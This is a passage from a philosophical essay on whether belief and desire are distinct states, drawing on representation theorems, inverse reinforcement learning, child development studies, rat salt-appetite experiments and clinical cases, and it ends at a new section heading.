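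The theorem shows only that Joan's preferences match those of a possible agent who has these credences and utilities and maximises expected utility, so the observer has not necessarily discovered two states in Joan's mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it doesn't follow that it is one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

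Nobody could be in Holmes's condition if beliefs and desires necessarily lead to the matching preferences. They may, but that is an extra assumption about minds that doesn't follow from the theorem. Easwaran (2014) similarly says in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that nothing in these theorems indicates that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

### Different pairs behind the same preferences

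Even if Joan has credences and utilities and always maximises expected utility, her preferences may not reveal what those credences and utilities are. In a note in *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier version of their paper, Meacham and Weisberg mention that Jeffrey's theorem doesn't guarantee a unique probability function. The following two readings of Joan's attitude to the shy guest's evening show how large the difference can be.

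| | Credence, first reading | Desirability, first reading | Credence, second reading | Desirability, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has company | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| He has no company | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Each credence on the second reading is the credence on the first multiplied by 1 + V/2, where V is the desirability on the first reading. Each new desirability is the old one divided by the same number. This number is 1.5 for his having company and 0.5 for his having none. The new credences still add up to 1, and credence times desirability stays the same in each row.

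Keeping the preferences the same is easy with only two outcomes, but the rule also works if we divide the outcomes more finely, for instance by whether the guest has company and whether there is dancing. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, the new desirability of any proposition is V divided by 1 + V/2, which increases with V. So Joan ranks all propositions in the same order on both readings.

Joan's state of mind is quite different on the two readings. On the first, she has no idea whether anyone will talk to the guest. On the second, she expects that somebody will, but would mind much more if nobody did. The multiplier has to stay positive, so the method would fail if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her. It would be odd if the lack of a limit were what gave her a definite opinion about whether anyone will talk to the guest.

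Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever else happens. Suppose Joan's firm may lay her off, and she is indifferent between winning £100 if she keeps her job and winning £100 if she loses it. On Savage's assumption, her credence in each outcome is 0.5. But she may be 80 per cent sure of keeping her job and value the money four times as much if she loses it. Multiplying the value of each prize by 0.625 if she keeps her job and by 2.5 if she loses it offsets the difference in probabilities, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. She would therefore make the same choices among all bets on her job. An observer who relied on Savage's assumption could predict these choices correctly but would wrongly conclude that Joan thinks she is as likely to lose her job as to keep it.

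Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on the circumstances in this way. Meacham and Weisberg think that people like us arguably have such utilities. If so, the uniqueness in Savage's theorem comes partly from what the observer assumes about Joan's desires, not only from her choices.

Lyle Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg produce such degrees of belief by replacing each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 become −0.75, 0 and 2. The order stays the same, so an agent who combined these degrees of belief with her utilities by a different rule could have Joan's preferences.

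Zynda responded that only the features shared by all the fitting representations are real, such as Joan's thinking one thing more likely than another. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. You would readily stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that your confidence differs much more between the first two claims than between the second two. Jeffrey's theory makes things worse for Zynda, because the representations that fit may not even rank likelihoods in the same order. In the table, company and no company are equally likely on one reading, while company is three times as likely on the other.

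### Working back from behavior to a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, computer scientists watch an agent act and infer the reward function it seems to be maximising. Economists face a similar problem when they study a series of choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they have been using closely related mathematics. Both groups assume that the agent passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. A function r gives the reward for each action in each state, p gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor β sets how much less later rewards count. When p describes what the agent herself expects, it plays the role of belief, and r plays the role of desire.

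Inferring goals from choices can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time against things like safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But recommendations can be good even if the inferred reward isn't the only one that fits the travellers' choices.

In the usual models, each choice has a random element, and the probabilities of the actions reveal only how much better one action is than another overall. If there are two states and two actions, behavior provides two numbers, one probability for each state. The reward function alone contains four. Even if the researcher already knows p and β, many reward functions will fit. Take any function h that gives each state a number, called its potential. Then change the reward to

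r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

Suppose the potential is 3 when Joan is beside the guest and 0 everywhere else. She now gets an extra reward for the step that takes her to him, but loses 3 on her next move, whatever she does. After discounting, the gain and the loss cancel, so the ranking of her plans stays the same. An observer can't tell from her behavior whether she likes arriving or the conversation.

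According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the ambiguity that remains when researchers have only an expert's behavior to go on. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions, and adds that rewards can differ in situations the agent never gets into. The ambiguity matters because, as Rawat and Rust note, two reward functions that fit the same behavior can predict different behavior once actions have different consequences.

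These results assume that the researcher knows how the agent gets from rewards to actions. That assumption is risky when the agent is a person, because people make systematic mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how an agent can depart from each standard model without leading the researcher to wrong conclusions about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a researcher can infer without knowing anything about how rational the agent is.

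They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule saying what to do in each state. The planner includes all the agent's rationality and biases. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from that reward to that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Joan's behavior then has at least three peculiar explanations:

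1. She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she is perfect at getting rewards.
2. Her rewards are the negative of these, and she is perfect at getting as little as possible.
3. She has no rewards at all, only a hard-wired policy.

All three fit her behavior perfectly. So does the ordinary explanation, that she wants people to be at ease and is fairly good, but not perfect, at bringing this about. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the ordinary explanation, if we measure it as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Joan's policy, and a program that generates her policy needs only a few more instructions to become any of the three peculiar explanations. So these are about as simple as any explanation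 that fits can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish the ordinary explanation from one that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that Joan wants people to be uncomfortable and is bad at bringing it about.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complex overall, because it has to include exactly how each bias affects her. For instance, people who have just thought of an irrelevant number will pay a different amount for chocolate, and the effect is different for wine. Their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since in some languages the ordinary explanation would be very short.

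The hard-wired explanation may also be simple only because it includes the ordinary explanation under another name. Suppose the shortest program for Joan's policy stores a picture of the party and a description of what she is aiming at, then searches for a way to achieve it. The hard-wired explanation calls this whole program her planner and says she has no rewards. I think this is a good reason not to conclude that Joan has no goal. But it depends on how she produces her behavior, which somebody who knew only her policy would not know.

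### What restores a unique answer

Researchers can often get a unique answer by adding assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe several recent examples. Anderson and colleagues (2025) worked out what professional tennis players believed about how the direction of a serve would affect their chances. To do this, they assumed that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they limited the form the beliefs could take. Economists more often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. With the beliefs fixed in this way, researchers can work out the rewards if they also know the discount factor and the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Kang and colleagues (2025) use an assumption of this sort. If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

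Another approach is to observe people in more varied conditions. Yao and colleagues (2024) show that watching experts who plan over different lengths of time can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Cao and colleagues (2021) had already shown that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) found that some predictions about how people would behave in new conditions don't require a unique reward function, because every reward function that fits the observed behavior gives the same prediction.

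De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, recommends interpreting a person's choices using what we already know about them. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf and we know that he hates them, he probably took it by mistake, perhaps believing that it was tuna. People ordinarily interpret each other this way, and it usually works well. But it requires earlier information about Ben's beliefs and desires, so it can't explain how choices alone would reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that people who agree about what others want must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation.

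These methods help measure beliefs and desires, but they don't test whether the two are separate. The tennis study infers what players believe by assuming what they want. Rational expectations is an assumption about people's beliefs that helps researchers infer their desires. The result about two environments depends on the reward function staying the same in both. An anti-Humean might deny this about Joan, because new circumstances could change how she conceives of the guest's situation and therefore what she wants.

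A researcher could test the assumption by inferring Joan's rewards from two environments and predicting what she would do in a third. A correct prediction would be some evidence that she has a stable goal. But an anti-Humean could expect the same success if Joan saw the guest's situation the same way each time. If the prediction were wrong, her goal might have changed, or the researcher might have misunderstood how she plans.

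### If the best interpretation is all there is

Lewis and Davidson held a view called interpretationism, on which having certain beliefs and desires consists in their being part of the best overall interpretation of the agent. If the best interpretation of Joan includes a credence function and a utility function, nothing more is needed for her to have beliefs and desires. Lewis and Davidson would therefore have rejected the choice between discovering two states in her and imposing two sets of numbers on her. Lewis thought that decision theory systematizes what everybody already assumes about belief, desire and choice. Where several interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is right. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Centigrade.

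The comparison works for some differences, such as doubling every utility, which changes nothing important. But it doesn't work for Joan's job, because being 80 per cent sure of keeping it and being 50 per cent sure are different opinions, not one opinion measured on two scales.

Meacham and Weisberg object to the idea that a representation theorem shows what a person's beliefs and desires are. If this is an empirical claim, they think the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. In experiments, people also reliably violate the theorems' conditions. If we adjust utilities whenever a choice doesn't fit, for example by saying that saving $10 on groceries brings a special satisfaction, then "utility" becomes whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief. Platts and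 Holton raised a similar problem about calling anything that moves a person a desire.

A weaker claim is that the theorem is approximately right about people. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, are better approximations. Another weaker claim is that the theorem would be right about us if our preferences met its conditions, but nobody has evidence about what people with such preferences would be like. We could also define beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem assigns. But then most people would have neither, because their preferences don't meet the conditions. People whose preferences do meet them would automatically maximise expected utility, so there would be no point in telling them that they ought to.

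These are strong objections to inferring beliefs and desires from a representation theorem, and they apply equally to utilities that researchers infer from a language model's choices. They are less effective against Lewis, who never relied on choices alone. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott, 2021) explains that Lewis also considered a person's sensory evidence, and thought that choices and evidence together would still leave radically different interpretations. He therefore ruled out some systems of belief and desire as ineligible. He also held that a state counts as a certain belief because of what states of that kind typically do, not only what they do in one person. So he could say that the injured Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs if Holmes's brain is now in a state that typically plays the role of those beliefs.

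In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that interpretationists can show how to work out what someone believes and wants from physical facts alone. They imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla but nothing about her mind. They argue that if he relies on existing decision theories, he will be left with too many interpretations, need a theory that doesn't apply to ordinary people, or need information he can't get. They also point out that a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind. The interpreter sees Karla's hand move towards a cup, and has to work out that she is choosing it *as tea*.

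Even if interpretationism is true, it doesn't establish the Humean theory. Elliott's model of Lewis's view includes "intrinsic values", which he describes as the part of a person's desires that is independent of her beliefs. An interpreter who starts with this model will find something independent of belief in everyone he interprets, because he has assumed it is there. McDowell could offer a different model, in which some ways of understanding a situation come with a motive. Both models might fit everything Joan would ever choose. The interpreter would then need some other reason to prefer one of them, perhaps the simplicity that Sinhababu appeals to.

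People's failure to maximise expected utility doesn't refute the Humean theory either. Someone who drives across town for cheaper groceries but not for a cheaper computer may still have separate beliefs and desires, but combine them in a way that decision theorists consider irrational. Prospect theory, which handles such cases better, also calculates how attractive an option is by combining the values of its outcomes, using weights that depend on their probabilities. A Humean and an anti-Humean could therefore agree about everything Joan would choose and still disagree about whether she could lose her desire to help the guest while still seeing his situation exactly as before.

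## Experiments and clinical cases in people and animals

A hormone injection or a brain injury might change what someone wants without changing their beliefs about the facts. Researchers have done something like this with rats, and some philosophers think neurologists have found it in patients.

Psychologists have also studied how people explain actions, which is a separate question from whether acting requires a separate desire. People might explain every action by beliefs and desires even if the brain didn't separate the two. They might also rarely mention desires, even if nobody ever acted without one.

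### What people say when they explain an action

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, collected everyday explanations and sorted the reasons people gave into beliefs and desires. Saying that a woman went to a café "because she wanted an authentic cappuccino" gives a desire reason. "Because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" gives a belief reason, and so does "because they have the best cappuccino", which leaves out the verb "thinks". By this method, Joan's "He was on his own" is a belief reason.

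In one study, 139 psychology students recalled the last time they had tried to explain an action of their own and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. When they gave reasons for their own actions, they cited an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires. For other people's actions, they cited 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires. The researchers found the same pattern in recorded conversations between pairs of students. Across nine studies from their laboratory, with over 1,300 participants and about 8,000 explanations, the difference averaged 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but reliable. The participants in the six main studies were undergraduates. Swiss researchers who repeated the work in an academic setting only partly confirmed the predicted differences.

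In another of the studies, fifty students described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent, and then explained why the other person had acted as they did. They cited an average of 0.98 beliefs and 0.60 desires. Strangers who heard recordings of the same stories cited an average of 0.60 beliefs and 0.78 desires for the same actions. The causes of those actions can't have depended on who was explaining them, so they can't account for the difference. Malle and colleagues think that the students could cite beliefs because they knew the other person well, and chose to because they wanted to present that person favourably. People may cite their own beliefs so often for similar reasons, rather than because they know that those beliefs moved them, as an anti-Humean might think.

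### Whether children understand desires before beliefs

Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested whether toddlers understand that other people can want different things. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of 159 children aged 14 or 18 months. With some of the children, she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, although nearly all the children preferred crackers. She then held out her hand and asked for some food. Most of the 18-month-olds gave her the food she had seemed to like, but the 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers either way.

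Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley (1990) found that children just under three could predict what a character would do from what he wanted. If a boy was looking for his rabbit and found it, they said he would stop looking. If he found a dog instead, they said he would look somewhere else. Children of this age did worse at predicting actions from a character's beliefs. The groups were small, but Wellman and David Liu got a similar result in 2004 with 75 children aged three to five. Of these children, 95 per cent could say what someone would choose when that person's desire differed from their own, and 84 per cent passed a similar test about beliefs. Only 59 per cent passed when the other person's belief was false.

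Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs much earlier. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in a place where she had no reason to expect it. Several later attempts to repeat findings of this kind failed. Even if children understand desires first, this shows at most that they have separate concepts of belief and desire. A child can learn the words "mum" and "doctor" years apart and later discover that both apply to the same person. Similarly, children could learn about beliefs and desires separately even if some states were both.

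Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler (2010) doubt that young children explain actions by mental states at all. In a standard test, Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and while he is out, his mother moves it to another. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the cupboard where the chocolate is now. Perner and Roessler think the children say this because they are considering what Maxi has reason to do. He needs the chocolate, and it is in that cupboard, so that is where he should go. This reasoning relies on facts about the situation and doesn't mention what Maxi believes or wants.

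The toddlers who handed over broccoli may be a problem for this proposal, since they didn't think broccoli was the better food. Perner and Roessler can reply that the toddlers took it to be a fact that broccoli was good for that woman. Competition is a harder case, because two players can't both win. A child who thinks only about what ought to happen will struggle to see that each player has a reason to stop the other. In 2013, Beate Priewasser, Perner and Roessler reported that children who failed a false-belief test also rarely tried to hinder their opponents in a game. But Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues had found in 2007 that three-year-olds could understand that two people wanted incompatible things before they understood false beliefs.

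Adults seem to work out another person's beliefs and desires together. In a study by Chris Baker and colleagues (2017), people watched animations of a student choosing between food trucks parked in two spaces, one of which was hidden from him by a building. In one animation, he walked past a Korean truck, looked round the building, saw a Lebanese truck and went back to the Korean one. Viewers tended to conclude that he had most wanted Mexican food and had thought he might find it behind the building. Baker and colleagues built a computer model that infers the student's beliefs and desires from his path, on the assumption that he plans rationally. It predicted the viewers' ratings well, especially those of his desires. It also did better than simpler models, such as one in which he knew from the start which trucks were there.

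This is good evidence that people can use a theory of beliefs and desires to interpret behavior. But every planner that Baker and colleagues compared had separate beliefs and desires, so they didn't test whether people sometimes explain an action only by how the person acting sees the situation. They also asked only about lunch, and both sides of the debate agree that a hungry student wants something to eat.

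### Whether ordinary explanations favour anti-Humeans

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that explanations which mention only a belief put the burden of proof on Humeans. As governor of Florida, Charlie Crist proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison and said he was doing it simply because he thought it was the right thing to do. Taken literally, his explanation includes only a belief. May's main example, adapted from Stephen Darwall, is Roberta, who grows up comfortably in a small town and then sees a film at university about the hardships of textile workers. She comes to believe that she has an obligation to help, and because of this belief she spends a few hours a week promoting a boycott.

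A rationalist needs to say only that Roberta's belief produced a desire to help. A Humean has to add a desire that she already had, such as a desire to do whatever is right. May thinks we should take people's explanations literally unless we have a clear reason not to. He also searched the web and found about 17.7 million results for phrases like "because she thought it was the right thing to do" and 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing."

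Humeans can reply that people leave the desire out because it is obvious. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining hasn't denied that she wanted to stay dry. People leave out beliefs in the same way. A woman who says she went to a café to have a cappuccino doesn't mention her belief that the café sells it, but nobody would conclude that she lacked that belief. Malle and colleagues hold that, in people's ordinary way of thinking, an intentional action requires both a belief and a desire. May's search results therefore show which phrases people use, but not which states they think were absent.

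If Perner and Roessler are right, this reply doesn't work for young children, because they can't be leaving out a desire they never thought of. For them, "He was on his own" would be the whole explanation of what Joan did. But an explanation that satisfies a three-year-old can still be incomplete.

May expects Humeans to say that the desire is present but unstated, and thinks they have to support this claim. The desire is obvious in the umbrella example but less clear in Roberta's boycott. Sinhababu infers from her shock and dismay at the film that she already wanted other people not to suffer. May answers that we can describe a case in which her moral belief leads her to act without any such prior desire. But describing the case doesn't show that a human being could be like that, and Sinhababu's theory is about what human beings are capable of.

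May compares Humeans to psychological egoists, who think that everyone ultimately acts from self-interest. We expect egoists to prove their case, because people often seem to act for the sake of others. But an egoist has to say that a kind person is wrong about her own motives, whereas a Humean can accept everything Crist said and add that he wanted to do the right thing, which he would hardly have denied. May wants to use ordinary explanations only to break a tie. He also doubts that simplicity can break it in the Humeans' favour, since psychologists have tended to distinguish more kinds of mental state over time, as they have with memory. He is probably right about simplicity, but both sides then need evidence about what produces actions.

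### Rats that sought a taste they had always hated

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat got a squirt of sugar solution, and after a third, it got nothing. The rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

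After at least 50 rounds of training, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The rats went straight to the salt lever, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. They hadn't tasted the salt since the injections, so they couldn't have learnt that it would now be pleasant. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction.

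Twelve rats is a small sample, but earlier researchers had found similar effects. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed into a bitter or sour liquid. When they later lacked salt, they sought out and drank the plain bitter or sour liquid. Robinson and Berridge added that a need for salt can turn strong avoidance into strong attraction at the first encounter.

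Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why this is surprising. If the rats had stored only a single value for how good or bad each lever's results had been, the salt lever's value would still have been negative after the injections. Their behavior makes more sense if they remembered that the lever meant saltiness, and their brains reassessed how good saltiness was in their new condition.

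In Robinson and Berridge's formula, leaving aside rewards expected later, a cue's attraction is its learned value plus the natural logarithm of a number κ, which depends on the current state of the body and brain. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. Normally κ is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the lever's attraction is also −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to about 150, its logarithm is about 5, and the attraction rises to 3. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, so κ must depend on what the cue predicts as well as on what the body lacks. The rat's memory of what the lever predicts and its need for salt contribute separately to the lever's attraction.

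This is close to what a Humean would hope to find. The rats had no new information about the lever, but their response to it reversed. Some anti-Humeans can accept this easily. Nagel claims only that some desires come from beliefs. He thinks that hunger simply comes over people, and he could say the same about a rat's appetite for salt. The result is harder for Dancy, who thinks that only beliefs motivate. He could say that salt deficiency is a condition that allows the belief about the lever to move the rat, but the same belief had previously moved the rat away from the lever. The deficiency would therefore have to determine which way the belief moves the rat, which is what Humeans think a desire does.

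An anti-Humean could also say that the lever came to look good to the rat. This fits McCormack's view that desires are appearances of value, and it would mean that the rat conceived of its situation differently. But the injections would have caused this change without giving the rat any new evidence, which makes it more like a change in desire than a change in belief.

The experiment is less informative about acting for a reason. Dayan and Berridge point out that pressing the metal lever had never produced salt, so the rats gained nothing by nibbling it. The lever attracted them whether or not approaching it would get them anything. Their behavior doesn't yet meet Davidson's standard, which requires wanting something and taking what one believes to be the means to it.

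### Learning what a goal is worth

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have studied actions that look more like means to an end. In a typical experiment, rats that aren't hungry learn to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later become hungry, they don't press more for it unless they have already eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this necessary step "incentive learning". Robinson and Berridge acknowledge similar findings from earlier experiments, in which rats that needed salt didn't perform actions that would get it until they had tasted it again in their new state.

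Incentive learning can also lower the value of a goal. If experimenters make a rat ill after it eats sugar, the rat may keep pressing a lever for sugar until it tastes sugar again and finds it disgusting. Dickinson has told a similar story about himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate some watermelon and then drank enough red wine to make himself sick. The next day he went looking for more watermelon and didn't discover that he could no longer stand it until he bit into a piece.

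Anti-Humeans could draw on these findings. The rat seems to learn from experience what the food is worth, much as it learns what the lever does, so perhaps valuing the food is a kind of belief about it. Dickinson, however, describes the rat in Humean terms. In 1990, he and Cecilia Heyes proposed that an animal's action is directed at a goal only if it depends on a belief about what the action will cause and a desire for that result. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that theories of learned associations can capture this belief–desire psychology.

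The experiments support Dickinson in one respect. Tasting the food again changes how much the rat presses the lever without teaching it anything about what pressing does, so the rat's expectations about pressing and the value it places on the food can vary independently. But the experiments don't show that this value is independent of everything the rat has learnt. A Humean can reply that the rat must like or dislike the taste before it can learn what the food is worth, and that liking a taste isn't a belief.

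### Wanting, liking and dopamine

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means something narrower than desire, namely a cue's pull on attention and behavior. This pull can conflict with what a person thinks is worth having, as when an addict craves a drug he no longer enjoys. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the state of the body, so the smell of food is more tempting to a hungry person.

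*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes evidence that the brain chemical dopamine affects wanting but not liking. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for food. But it doesn't reliably change the reactions, such as licking their lips, that researchers use to judge how much rats like a taste.

Sinhababu thinks that desires always affect both motivation and pleasure, but the pleasure he means is that of thinking one will get what one wants. A rat licking its lips is reacting to the taste itself, so this result doesn't refute him. To do that, researchers would have to show that an animal worked hard for something without taking pleasure in the prospect of getting it, which would be difficult with a rat.

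Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats. When rats that lacked salt saw the salt lever, a marker of neural activity rose by 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. Salt deficiency without the lever had smaller effects in fewer regions. Each of the four groups had only about five rats, so the exact percentages could easily be different in a larger study.

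It isn't clear that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens makes animals want salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite, although inactivating the region had reduced the animals' motivation for salt. This result may be compatible with Robinson and Berridge's, because eating salt and approaching a cue for it are different behaviors.

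In *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value*, Bosulu, Hétu and colleagues combined brain-imaging studies of people and concluded that wanting and needing involve distinct brain systems. They think that a need can direct someone towards a thing, but that wanting does more to make the person act. This fits the Humean idea that registering a fact about oneself isn't the same as being moved by it. But the researchers compared bodily needs with the pull of rewards, and a person's judgment that she ought to help someone may work differently from either.

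### Patients who judge normally but may not care

Damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eyes, can ruin someone's life while leaving their intelligence intact. A patient known as EVR went bankrupt and got divorced twice after surgeons removed a tumour from this area, but he did well on tests of moral reasoning. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients like him refute the claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate. They use moral words correctly and agree with other people about what is right, but their judgments don't seem to motivate them. She also relied on tests of skin conductance, which detect slight sweating. Most people sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures, but these patients didn't when they simply looked at them.

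Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that nobody had shown that these patients lack moral motivation. Someone can say what a stranger in a story should do without judging that he himself ought to do anything now, and we expect only judgments about what to do oneself to motivate. EVR's troubles also came more from rash decisions than from immoral ones. Skin conductance does not measure motivation, and the patients' skin responses were close to normal when the experimenters asked them to describe the pictures.

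The patients' moral judgments may not be entirely normal either. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six people with this kind of damage and found them unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save several. This gives anti-Humeans some evidence that the patients' moral understanding is impaired too. Even if Roskies is right about the patients, Dancy can treat brain damage as he treats tiredness, as something that stops beliefs from moving people as they otherwise would.

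Psychopaths have seemed to know what is wrong and not care, but they may lack moral beliefs as well as moral motivation. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, so they may not have understood the difference. However, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, perhaps because they hoped to make a good impression.

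Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to call every act wrong in order to look good. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that people consider exactly half of these wrong even when no rule forbids them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others, although those with greater emotional deficits did somewhat worse. In 2018 Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgments.

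An anti-Humean can answer that someone can sort acts by what other people consider wrong without believing that the acts are wrong, just as an anthropologist can learn the rules of a religion she doesn't share. Perhaps psychopaths know which acts people condemn but don't believe that these acts are wrong. This objection to Aharoni's test is reasonable, but if the only sign that a psychopath lacks the belief is that he isn't moved, it is circular, as McDowell's explanation of the two women at the party threatened to be.

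### Depression and loss of motivation

The argument from listlessness depends on people who keep their moral beliefs but lose their motivation, and people with depression seem like obvious candidates. Michael Treadway and colleagues (2012) repeatedly had people choose between an easy task for a dollar and a harder one for more money. The harder task was pressing a button about 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger. People with depression chose it less often than other people did, and the size and likelihood of the reward affected their choices less.

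This is evidence that depression reduces the effort people will make for a reward. But the depressed participants may have wanted the money less, expected to enjoy it less, or believed the task would be too tiring. Treadway and colleagues also didn't ask them to do anything they thought they ought to do. To support the argument from listlessness, researchers would need to measure people's moral beliefs and motivation before and during depression, and find that only the motivation had changed.

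Some patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, may do nothing for hours unless somebody prompts them. They show a clearer separation between responding to a reward and working for it. Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked 13 of these patients to squeeze a handgrip. The patients squeezed harder when instructed to, but not when it would win them more money. Yet their skin responses were similar to those of patients with Parkinson's disease, who did squeeze harder for larger sums.

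These patients seem to have registered what the money was worth without being moved by it. A Humean can say their desire for money was missing or too weak, while a rationalist can say they judged the money worth having but the injury kept this judgment from motivating them. The patients' response to instructions doesn't decide between these explanations either, because they may have wanted to do what the experimenters asked or may have responded simply because somebody asked.

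### What neuroscience can add to the dispute

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder uses neuroscience to argue that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. This means that perceiving or thinking of the thing contributes to a learning signal that dopamine carries in the person's brain. On this view, motivation and pleasure are normal effects of a desire, not the desire itself. In principle, researchers could then find out whether Joan wanted the guest to have company without relying on whether she crossed the room.

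In 2010 Schroeder, Roskies and Shaun Nichols applied this idea to moral motivation. They noted that the brain's reward system strongly influences the regions that select actions. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine and find it hard to start voluntary movements. Schroeder and his co-authors see this as a problem for the view that moral beliefs can control action without help from desires.

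The difficulty is serious for Dancy but not for Nagel. A rationalist who thinks that moral beliefs produce desires would expect them to do so through whatever brain system desires depend on. Roberta's new belief might, for example, motivate her by causing her reward system to treat the workers' welfare as a reward. To test this, researchers would need to know what her reward system responded to before she saw the film. If it already responded to other people's suffering, that would support Sinhababu. If it began to do so only after she came to believe she should help, and nothing she already wanted explained the change, that would support the rationalist.

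Even this might not be decisive. May thinks a rationalist can appeal to a disposition to want whatever one believes is right, much as Friedrich appeals to a capacity. On this view, the disposition isn't a desire because it has no goal of its own, but a Humean would still call it a standing desire. In either case, her reward system would start to respond to the workers' welfare once she had formed the belief, so researchers could not tell from this response whether the rationalist or the Humean was correct.

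Matteo Colombo argued in 2017 that computational neuroscience may count against the Humean theory. He thinks the theory is false if brains are basically prediction machines, because a kind of prediction would then move people, not a separate desire. So the same brain could seem to support either side, depending on whether researchers describe it in terms of rewards or predictions. But anyone who describes it in terms of predictions has to explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever when it had only ever led to a taste they found disgusting.

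## Models of the mind that write goals as predictions

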